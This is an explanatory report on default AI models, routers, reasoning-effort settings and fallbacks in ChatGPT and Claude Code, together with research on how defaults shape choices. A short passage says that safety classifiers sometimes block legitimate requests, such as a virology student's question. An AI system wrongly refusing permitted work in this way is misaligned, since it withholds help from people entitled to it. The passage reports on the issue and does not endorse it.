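# Default Models, Automatic Routing and Settings in AI Products: Effects on Safety, Accountability and Regulation

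## What are default models, reasoning settings and routers?

A default is the option that applies when a person chooses nothing. AI products have many defaults because the company behind a chatbot usually runs several large language models (programs that learn from a very large body of text to produce text of their own), which differ in ability, speed and cost. The *default model* is the one that answers unless the user or an administrator picks another. Users can switch models in the *model picker*, a menu in the app where they select a model or a reasoning level. A product could instead have no default and make everyone choose before going on, which is called *active choice*.

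A *reasoning model* works through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes longer and costs more. A second setting, *reasoning effort*, controls how much of this it does. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, labels this setting "thinking" in its menus. A *router* is software that selects which model answers each request, so two questions in the same conversation can go to different models.

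These choices matter for safety because different models, or the same model at different effort levels, can differ in how often they get medical questions wrong and in how they respond to dangerous requests. People who don't change the settings get the model and effort level that someone else chose.

### One question, from the text box to the answer

Suppose that in the last week of November 2026 somebody asks ChatGPT whether it is safe to take two particular medicines together. Which model answers depends largely on the person's subscription. OpenAI's help page for that period, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, says that users of the Free plan and of Go, the cheapest paid plan, get GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the fastest and lowest-cost model in a family of three; the others are Terra, a middle option, and Sol, which OpenAI designed for complex work. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*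 announced the change to Luna in August and promised the same users unlimited text chats from the following week. *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, described the change as more chats with a weaker model.

Luna is not quite a default model, because Free users cannot switch to Sol without paying and nobody can select Luna in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. Free users do have a default level of effort. ChatGPT answers quickly unless the user selects Think in the message box or, on a phone, opens a menu and selects Think harder. The same model then spends longer on the question.

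OpenAI's pages differ on which version of Luna Free users get. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) assigns Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, with their rollout due to start the next day. The late-November help page and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, as it stood on 2 December, both list GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither of these later pages explains the discrepancy, but they are the better guide to what a Free user gets now.

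A subscriber to Plus, the next plan up, can set the effort with a slider. Instant gives fast answers, Medium is standard thinking and High is extended thinking. Plus does not include the two higher levels, Extra High and Pro. GPT-6 Sol is used at every level from Instant to Extra High, while Pro uses a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does not state on its help page which level a new paying user starts on. It does say that when a new model arrives, anyone whose picker is set to "Latest" moves to that model at the same effort level, while anyone who has explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol stays on it. Where the November update has arrived, "Latest" means GPT-6.2, so a subscriber who chose "Latest" months ago has switched models without changing any settings.

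The table covers ordinary chats. Its message counts for Business, the plan for teams, come from the 3 December version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

| Plan | Model that answers | Levels the user can choose | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | Instant, or Think | Everyday text chats have no fixed limit; image creation, file uploads and other tools have their own |
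| Plus | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.2 where it has arrived | Instant, Medium, High | ChatGPT may continue with another available model |
| Pro, $100 a month | As Plus; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share one weekly allowance |
| Pro, $200 a month | As Plus; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | After the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium |
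| Business | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | The two Pro models share 15 messages a month on a Standard seat, or 50 a week on a Premium seat |
| Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol as it rolls out; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro, within the workspace's permissions | Depends on the workspace's own limits |

Software may still change the choice after the plan, model and level are set. In ChatGPT Business, it can add reasoning automatically when the picker is set to Instant, and members control this through a setting called "Higher intelligence". A Business member who asks about the two medicines at Instant may therefore get a more considered answer than the label suggests. The extra reasoning can also use part of the member's reasoning allowance while the picker still shows Instant. Plus and Pro subscribers do not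 have this setting on the web, and OpenAI refers them to the picker.

This feature adjusts effort, not the model, since GPT-6 Sol powers Instant and the levels above it. Earlier in 2026, the feature switched between two models, which made it a router in the full sense. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking as separate choices, with an option to turn automatic switching between them on or off. Users may find the difference between adjusting effort and switching models hard to notice, but it matters to anyone who wants to know which system produced a piece of advice.

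While the model writes, a *safety classifier* may also be running. This is a smaller AI system that flags requests or actions judged risky. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes classifiers that check the output for misuse in biology and cybersecurity as the model generates it. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system may pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation and its context. If the larger model judges the output disallowed, the system withholds it. A question about two common medicines should pass, but a virology student's question about how a pathogen spreads might be flagged. A harmless request or action that a classifier flags is called a *false positive*. OpenAI concedes on its help page that the safeguards can occasionally affect legitimate requests.

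Finally, the account's usage can change the answer. Our Free user has no fixed cap on everyday text, although OpenAI keeps safeguards against abuse. The $200 Pro subscriber has paid for the strongest model in the chat, but when the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance runs out, the next question goes to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which is an older generation of model working at a lower level of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro might be a closer substitute, and the subscriber may still have allowance for it, but ChatGPT does not switch to it automatically. The subscriber has to select GPT-5.6 Sol in the menu and then choose Pro.

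ChatGPT shows when an allowance will reset, where that information is available, and OpenAI commits to notifying users if it temporarily restricts their usage for suspected misuse. The help page contains no similar commitment to name the model that takes over after a user reaches a limit. A user could therefore know when the better model will return without being told which model is answering in the meantime.

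When ChatGPT acts on a user's behalf, such as by sending a message or paying for a booking, another default determines whether it asks first. A *verification prompt* asks the user to check an answer or confirm an action. A *permission prompt* is a verification prompt in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser) asks for approval before it acts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT has since August asked users of its Apple Messages plugin by default to approve the text and recipients before it sends anything. The notes also describe a more unusual case. GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September, came with monitoring for cases in which an agent may have misread its instructions. When the monitor finds one, it may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide how to proceed. Such prompts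 work only if people read them, and *approval fatigue* is the habit of approving them unread after seeing many.

### Three reasons for a switch

An AI product can switch to a different model for reasons of quality and cost, for safety, or because the user's allowance has run out. In each case, the user may notice only that the answer reads differently from the last one, but each cause has a different remedy.

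*Capability routing* weighs the expected quality of an answer against its cost and delay. Depending on how hard the question looks, it can move a request up to a slower model or down to a cheaper one. The company that runs the router also pays for the computing, so users have reason to wonder whose interest the router serves. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that many users found the router OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in 2025 opaque, and that, because it did not always pick the most capable model, some suspected OpenAI of quietly steering expensive requests to cheaper models. This suspicion does not prove that OpenAI did so. Users cannot easily distinguish a router that sends easy questions to a small model from one that sacrifices quality to save money. If they can override the router, they can choose the stronger model themselves.

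In *safety routing*, the system sends a request to another model because it judges the content sensitive or dangerous. It does this regardless of the request's difficulty, so even a simple question about a toxin can trigger the switch. The review process that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 is similar, but the larger model checks an answer instead of writing one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does use a second model to answer some flagged requests. Choosing a stronger model by hand may not help a user whose request was wrongly flagged. That user needs a way to show that the request was harmless, or a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

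Usage limits switch models based on how much the account has already used, not on how difficult or dangerous the question is. The same question about two medicines can therefore go to GPT-6 Pro on a Monday and to a model of the previous generation on a Friday. A user who reaches a limit can wait, pay for more usage where the plan allows it, or pick another model that still has allowance left. The company chooses to switch models at the limit and could stop the service instead. OpenAI has moved in that direction with voice conversations. Since September, Plus and Pro users who reach their voice limit no longer drop to a smaller voice model.

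A *fallback* is a switch to another model after a request is flagged for safety reasons or a usage limit is reached. Users who are told only that a "fallback model" is answering therefore cannot tell which of these caused the switch.

### Who can change which setting

The developer, the company that trains the model, has the widest control. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of the app. It chooses the default model for each plan, decides which levels of effort a plan includes, builds the classifiers and sets the usage limits. Its help page describes no switch for users to control the classifiers, and its support staff do not reset usage limits on request.

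A *deployer* is an organisation that offers or uses an AI system built by another company, such as a pharmacy chain whose website chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, or an employer that buys ChatGPT for its staff. In the employer's case, there is also a workspace administrator, who may control which models each member can use. Defaults vary by model. According to a version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* from earlier in 2026, the GPT-5.5 models are available by default in Enterprise workspaces, but owners have to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before staff can use it in ChatGPT Work, which is for longer office tasks, or in Codex, which is for programming. The individual user chooses last, from the options that remain available.

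The pharmacy chain would normally use an application programming interface (API) rather than the ChatGPT app. An API lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The chain's programmers specify the model in their code and can also set the reasoning effort there, so customers on its website may never see a model picker. The ChatGPT app's defaults do not apply to the API, and the available models can differ too. OpenAI does not offer GPT-5.6 Terra in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but any developer with API access can build a product on it. Even within ChatGPT, one name can refer to two versions of a model. In August, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Chat that was tuned for everyday conversation, while Work and Codex kept the earlier version under the same name.

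GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, reached programmers and some ChatGPT subscribers in different ways. OpenAI's *Catatan rilis* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its release notes, lists the model in the API under its own identifier, "gpt-6.1-terra", which programmers write into a request to use it. In ChatGPT Work, some Plus and Pro users could find GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium among their default presets in place of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light, without having changed any settings themselves.

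## How strongly do defaults shape what people choose?

Changing a default affects only the people who leave the setting alone, so its influence depends on how many people do that. Economists and psychologists have measured this for more than twenty years, mostly outside software. The best-known result comes from studies of the 401(k), a retirement account that many American employers offer their staff.

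Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees who had to sign up for a 401(k) with later recruits whom the employer enrolled automatically unless they opted out. About half joined when they had to sign up, against 86% when enrolment was the default. Many of the later recruits also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

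The contribution rate and the fund resemble an AI product's settings more closely than enrolment does. Employees could choose from a range of rates and funds, and many ended up with a combination that hardly any employees had chosen before.

### The average effect, in percentage points

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. In each comparison, some participants had to opt in to an option and others had to opt out. The average effect of the default was *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

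Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around the average. If employees' contribution rates have a standard deviation of 3% of salary, a *d* of 0.68 means the default raises the average contribution by about 2% of salary.

Yes-or-no choices need a conversion. Jachimowicz and colleagues used the arcsine transformation, in which p₀ is the share of people who take the option when they must opt in and p₁ the share who take it when it is preselected:

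d = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₀)

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users select its stronger, slower model while a faster one is the default. If making the stronger model the default had an average effect (*d* = 0.68), its share would rise to about 38%. The calculation is 2 arcsin(√0.10) ≈ 0.64, then 0.64 + 0.68 = 1.32, and p₁ = sin²(1.32 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.38. If half the users already chose the stronger model, the same *d* would raise its share to 81%. The pension result, a rise from 50% to 86%, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.80. Across the 38 yes-or-no comparisons in the meta-analysis, the average shift was 27 percentage points.

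These figures compare opposite defaults, so they don't show what people would choose without one. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein on organ donation. When donation was the default, 82% of participants agreed to donate, compared with 42% when it was not. Among participants who had to make an active choice, 79% agreed. Relative to active choice, the default not to donate lowered agreement by 37 points, while the default to donate raised it by only three. Similarly, making a fast model the default could reduce use of a stronger model that most users would pick if asked to choose.

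The effect also varies widely between studies. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant negative effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so a company can't assume that its default will change what 27% of its users choose.

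### Why people keep the preset option

Researchers have proposed three explanations, and each predicts something different for a choice of AI model.

The simplest explanation for why defaults influence choices is that keeping one takes less effort than changing it. If this is the main reason people stay with a default model, the default should have a weaker effect when the model picker is beside the message box than when it is deep in a settings page.

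People may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. If so, users who trust the company's judgement should be more likely to keep a default model than users who think the company chose it to save money. Some ChatGPT users suspected that OpenAI made its 2025 router the default to save money.

Finally, a default can become the reference point against which people judge the alternatives. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, so they hesitate to give up what they already have. A new user should therefore have little attachment to any model, while a long-standing user may feel a replacement as a loss even if the new model is better on most tasks.

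To test these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design triggered each mechanism. Default effects were larger in studies with more implied endorsement or a stronger reference point. Both results were barely statistically significant, and the reference-point result was not significant in a further check. Effort made no measurable difference.

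The effort of opting out may still matter, because the experiments rarely varied it. Real institutions do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

### Does the headline figure survive publication bias?

A published average will be too high if researchers and journals don't publish experiments that found no effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found no sign that it had inflated their average. One test even suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, which would raise the average to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are less reliable when results vary this much.

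The sharpest dispute concerns *nudges*, which change how options are presented without removing any of them or much altering anyone's financial incentives. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and others include reminders, clearer labels and comparisons with neighbours. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined about 450 effects from more than 200 studies and found an average *d* of 0.45, which a later correction lowered to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques they compared, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also found publication bias and calculated that a severe bias would cut the average for all nudges to almost zero, but they doubted that it was so severe.

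Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that fit best. The average effect of all nudges fell to 0.04. For nudges that only supply information, the data were clearly more consistent with no effect.

Mertens and colleagues group defaults with changes to the range of options and to their consequences, in a category they call decision structure. Maier and colleagues estimated an effect size of 0.12 for this category, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and judged the evidence undecided. They did not estimate defaults separately. In the chatbot example, an effect of 0.12 would raise the stronger model's share from 10% to 14%, and the interval runs from no change to 26%. When Maier and colleagues kept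 only the most precise estimate from each study, the effect size rose to 0.23, and the data favoured an effect over none by about three to one. Their reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that 0.68 is precise, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used another correction and also found an average effect near zero for nudges in general. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects to both reanalyses because their models assume that true effects spread symmetrically around the average. If that average is near zero, about half of all nudges would push people the wrong way, yet 91% of the observed estimates are positive. Under the models, the gap exists because negative results went unpublished. It is equally possible that most nudges do very little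 and a few do a lot, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

That objection seems right, but Replication Index's replacement figures are less persuasive. They average only the positive half of the models' estimated effects, which gives 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model, but any wide spread around zero has a positive average once the negative half is removed. A better conclusion is that an average over reminders, portion sizes and pension defaults is a poor guide to any one of them.

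Large trials whose results could not be withheld offer another check. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

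This result concerns nudges other than defaults. The working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), *RCTs to Scale*, explains that they excluded the only trial that changed a default so that the remaining trials would be comparable. Most of these used letters, emails and reminders. Government teams rarely have the power to change a default, and DellaVigna and Linos expect that such changes would have had larger effects. Their finding shows how far a published average can shrink at scale, but it does not measure how much the average effect of defaults would shrink.

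### How pension effects shrink over time

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studies defaults directly and tracks savings for longer than the early research did. Between 2005 and 2011, nine American firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The paper compares 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

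Early studies suggested that 85% of employees would accept automatic increases in their contributions. Under that assumption, a projection from the first year of contributions showed the policies raising savings by 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when it was based on tracking what employees did later.

Part of the reason is that people without the default caught up. Among employees who had to sign up, participation rose from about 25% in their first month to 80% by the twentieth, according to a graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. People also rejected the automatic increases more often than expected. In 21 plans with this feature, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The remaining losses came from the pension system. Many employees changed jobs before they had a full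 right to their employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42% of the balances.

Nine firms are a small sample, and the investment company Vanguard's records show higher acceptance of automatic increases, at 60% or more. Using Vanguard's rates raised the estimate for firms with automatic increases by only 0.4% of income.

The part of this decline caused by cashing out has no parallel in AI products, but users can catch up in a similar way. Those who need a stronger model may find it within weeks whatever the default, in which case a first-day comparison would exaggerate the default's lasting effect. The repeated refusals are also relevant to any product that keeps raising a setting on the user's behalf.

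### The closest software parallel: search engines

The nearest equivalent to changing a default AI model is a field experiment on search engines, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). The comparison is close because a search engine is free to switch, people use it many times a day, and most of them never chose it. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited Americans who searched on a laptop or desktop computer, almost all of them with Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used for the next two months, and the final analysis covered 1,461 people. The table shows how the Google users divided their searches between search engines after different treatments.

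| Group | What the researchers did | Share of searches on Bing near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed participants how to change their bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through setting it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Paid them to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Paid them $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

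When researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% opted for Bing, but many of the users had little experience of it. Among those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when the researchers then asked them to choose, and their ratings of its quality had risen. A default can therefore last because people never find out what the alternative is like.

In the default-change group, inattention helped keep people on Bing. These participants could return to Google after two days, and at first many did. Among those who had accepted the offer, Bing's share fell to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When Allcott and colleagues asked those still using Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. The 18-point gap in the table between the switch-bonus and default-change groups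 also suggests an effect of inattention, since only the switch-bonus group was later prompted to choose. The two groups also differed in payment and in time spent with Bing, so the gap is only a rough measure of inattention.

Allcott and colleagues built a statistical model from these results to separate the causes. They estimate that the effort of switching hardly matters and that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine. This somewhat supports the view that effort is not the main reason people keep defaults, although everyone in the study used a browser where the setting is a few clicks away.

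Many of the other users had only mild preferences. A $1 payment brought Bing's share to 31% over two weeks, but a $25 payment brought it only to 74%. The wrong default harms people who strongly prefer one product if they don't notice it. Allcott and colleagues calculate that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points and leave consumers worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year. If browsers started with Bing and asked users to choose after a trial period, Google's share would fall by 15 points and consumers would be hardly any worse off.

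People may stay with a default after it gets worse, which matters for anyone who relies on users to notice the decline. The team secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the people it paid to use Bing. Participants rated the search engine lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The data are consistent with a fall of up to nine points, so some people may have left, but most did not.

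The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and better educated than the average American adult, and only 136 of them were in the default-change group. They also knew about the change and had agreed to it. When a company replaces a default model without telling anyone, users might be slower to react than these participants. But a chatbot's tone can change noticeably with its model, which could make the switch more obvious than a new search results page.

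### When defaults are strong, weak or counterproductive

Defaults have the strongest effect when people don't care much about the choice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects for consumer products and, less certainly, smaller ones for environmental decisions. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the same team, suggests that people have firmer and more divided views about the environment, whereas few mind which search engine they use. For most users, choosing between two chatbot models is probably more like choosing a search engine, though not for a programmer who relies on one of them all day.

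Time pressure may also strengthen a default. White and colleagues ran four experiments in which people could give money to a charity or service organisation, with either giving or not giving as the default. The default made a clear difference when people decided quickly, in some experiments within two seconds, and little or none when they took longer. The same may apply to chatbot users who want an answer without studying a menu. Two earlier studies found no effect of decision time, but White and colleagues argue that neither made people decide fast enough to test it. Time pressure doesn't easily explain pension enrolment, where employees have weeks to decide and the default still has a strong effect.

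In data from more than 11,000 respondents, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) found that how well many behavioural interventions work also depends on how attentive and experienced people are. A default tested on a company's most active users might therefore have a different effect on people who open the app once a month.

Telling people about a default does not necessarily weaken its effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review article, reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge was disclosed. This finding concerns nudges in general, but if it holds for AI models, a notice naming the default model would inform users without leading many of them to switch.

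The strength of a default affects where to set it when options run from low to high, as levels of reasoning effort do. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) advise organisations that want to raise the average to set a weak default just above the level that many people would choose for themselves, but say that a strong default can be set well above it. A weak default at the highest reasoning level could fail because users who dislike the wait would open the menu and pick something faster.

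Sometimes a default drives people away from the option it favours. White and colleagues cite a study of parents deciding whether their sons should have the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of several cancers. The share of parents who accepted the vaccine was 75% when they had to opt in and 52% when they had to opt out. They also cite research on computers and holiday packages in which preset options put off buyers who were sceptical of them. Users who already suspect an AI company of cutting costs could react the same way to a cheaper default model, if they notice it.

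## Do people who use AI keep the default model and reasoning level?

AI companies know which settings their users choose but publish little about it. The best public evidence comes from three occasions when a company changed a default and then disclosed something about how users reacted. In August 2025 OpenAI made routing the default in ChatGPT, and four months later it removed routing from its free and cheapest plans. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, then raised it again in April.

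Economists call such events natural experiments. Because nobody randomly assigned users to the old or the new default, anything else that changed at the same time can distort the result.

### The GPT-5 launch, per 1,000 users

Before 7 August 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning stage. The launch entry for GPT-5 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes the new default as "a single auto-switching system" for all logged-in users. Its router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. Paying subscribers could also select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, themselves.

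Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released figures on how many people used a reasoning model each day. The share had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers.

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, inferred from the earlier figures that few people had used the old picker to upgrade from GPT-4o. That is probably right for free users but less certain for Plus subscribers, because a daily share can be much smaller than the share who ever change the setting. If everyone who used a reasoning model did so on just one day a week, 7% a day would amount to about half of all subscribers.

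The arcsine formula converts the rise among Plus subscribers to a *d* of about 0.49, and the rise among free users to a *d* between 0.34 and 0.54. Both are below the average of 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults. But the router used the reasoning model only for questions it classified as hard enough, so somebody who asked only easy questions that day would not be counted in Altman's figures, even if they kept the default settings.

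Several other things changed in the same week:

- **The model was new and heavily publicised.** Fortune (2025) described the launch, including the router, as heavily hyped. Curious subscribers may have selected Thinking to try it out, and free users may have asked harder questions than usual.
- **Older models disappeared.** People who would have stayed with GPT-4o could not, so the later figures partly describe users who had lost their previous default.
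- **The limits favoured automatic switching.** According to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, Plus subscribers could at first send 200 messages a week to Thinking if they selected it themselves, while automatic switches did not count. Altman announced an increase to 3,000 on 10 August, probably too late to affect his figures much, but early enough to confuse any later comparison.
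- **The launch was gradual and the router had faults.** OpenAI introduced GPT-5 slowly, so some users may still have had the old system when Altman gave his figures. VentureBeat reported that a broken "autoswitcher" sent prompts to the wrong model.

These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, especially for Plus subscribers, who could have picked Thinking because of the publicity. Free users had no model picker at launch, so most of their increase probably came from the router. The figure for free users is therefore the better evidence that a default can give people a kind of model they had hardly ever chosen.

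At least seven times as many free users were now using a reasoning model each day. Reasoning models cost more to run, so by this measure the router increased the use of expensive models. This gives some reason to doubt the suspicion that OpenAI introduced the router to save money, although it may still have saved money on questions that didn't go to a reasoning model.

### The rollback for Free and Go users

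On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free users and Go subscribers to a reasoning model. They would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu in the message box. OpenAI said it did this to "maximize choice".

That reason is hard to accept as it stands. OpenAI wrote that free users could "still" select reasoning, so that option was not new, and they lost the option of letting the software decide. OpenAI had also created the router partly so that people would not have to use the model picker. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* notes that Altman had conceded earlier in the year, "We hate the model picker as much as you do."

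A source familiar with the matter gave another explanation to WIRED, the technology magazine that first reported the rollback. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the source said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. It kept the router for Plus and Pro users and left open the possibility of returning it to the free plan once the technology improved.

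WIRED relied on one unnamed source and did not report how large the decline was. If its account is correct, some people who disliked the default used the product less instead of changing the setting. They had a partial remedy in the "Answer now" button, which OpenAI had added to cut the reasoning short. In the search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, hardly anyone left Bing when its results secretly got worse. A long wait is much easier to notice than a weaker answer, which could explain the difference. It would also give companies a reason to prefer fast defaults even when slower ones answer better, because users react to delays at once but may never notice errors.

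Cost may be another reason for the rollback. Gizmodo argued that OpenAI was relying on many free users not to check which model they had, and assumed that they would have to select Thinking again on every visit. OpenAI could have had this reason as well as the ones that it and WIRED gave. OpenAI also ended safety routing for these users as part of the rollback, on the grounds that the Instant model had improved.

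OpenAI's announcement did not give the most useful figure, the share of free users who kept using a reasoning model after 11 December. If most of the 70 in every 1,000 had come to value it, many should have started selecting Thinking themselves. A fall back below ten in every 1,000 would mean that the router had changed the answers users received but not their habits. In March 2026, Free and Go users still had to select Thinking manually.

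Paying subscribers kept automatic switching, but OpenAI made it less prominent. On 17 March 2026, it redesigned ChatGPT's model picker to show Instant, Thinking and, on some plans, Pro, and moved automatic switching behind a "Configure" button (Devicebase, *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT*, 2026). Automatic switching stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used it, so those users could keep their old default without doing anything.

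A default can also change while its name stays the same, and counting how many users kept or changed a setting would not reveal this. OpenAI shortened the Standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, saying that users preferred faster responses, and shortened it slightly again on 3 February. The January change also shortened the Extended thinking time by mistake, and OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February, so for 25 days people who had deliberately chosen more reasoning got less than before.

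### Claude Code: most users kept the lower setting

The clearest company statement about who changes a default concerns users of Claude Code, a tool for programmers. They might have seemed likely to change the default, because many of them use the tool throughout the working day and they can change its reasoning effort by typing "/effort".

Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February 2026 with effort set to high by default. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used too much of their allowance. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March.

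Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, called the new level a "sweet spot" for most users. He wrote that Anthropic tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf but considered this change important enough to make, with a dialog that announced it and let them opt out. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with notices at startup, a more visible effort selector and the return of "ultrathink", a keyword that asks for more reasoning. Even so, "most users retained the medium effort default".

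Anthropic gives no percentage, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and it doesn't explain why these users kept the default. Some probably found medium good enough, and for simple tasks it may have been the better choice. Others may have closed the dialog without reading it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that many users accused Anthropic of not highlighting the change, although Cherny pointed to the pop-up. Users may also have taken the default as advice. Anthropic calls the default effort "the recommended balance for everyday work" in its training material for Claude's chat and Cowork, a tool for office tasks.

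Two other faults affected Claude Code that spring, and one overlapped with the lower default. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. Some complaints also do not fit the change in default effort. An analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, traced a decline to late February, before the default changed. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude Code sloppy even at maximum effort.

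The complaints are therefore a poor measure of how medium effort affected the quality of the work. The overlap matters less for the finding that most people kept the default, because a tool that seemed to be getting worse gave them, if anything, an extra reason to try a higher setting.

Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less for simple tasks. Claude Code users could already have raised the effort level themselves, but they asked for a different default for everyone. This makes sense if they doubted that their colleagues would change the setting, or resented having to discover the problem. When Nolan wrote in mid-April, however, Pro subscribers could not change the default in Cowork or in Claude's desktop app.

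By late April, the default effort level for a newer model, Opus 4.7, was "xhigh", which is above high. Someone who always used the latest Opus model and never changed the effort setting would have gone from high to medium, back to high and then to xhigh in under three months.

### The users who demanded GPT-4o back

The best-known resistance to an AI default began on the day GPT-5 launched, when users found that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as well as replacing it as the default. Within hours, thousands posted petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers, at first behind a setting that revealed older models. It then put GPT-4o in every paying user's model picker and added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking, which let subscribers override the router. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

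*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had built creative or business routines around its style, so even a more capable replacement could disrupt those routines.

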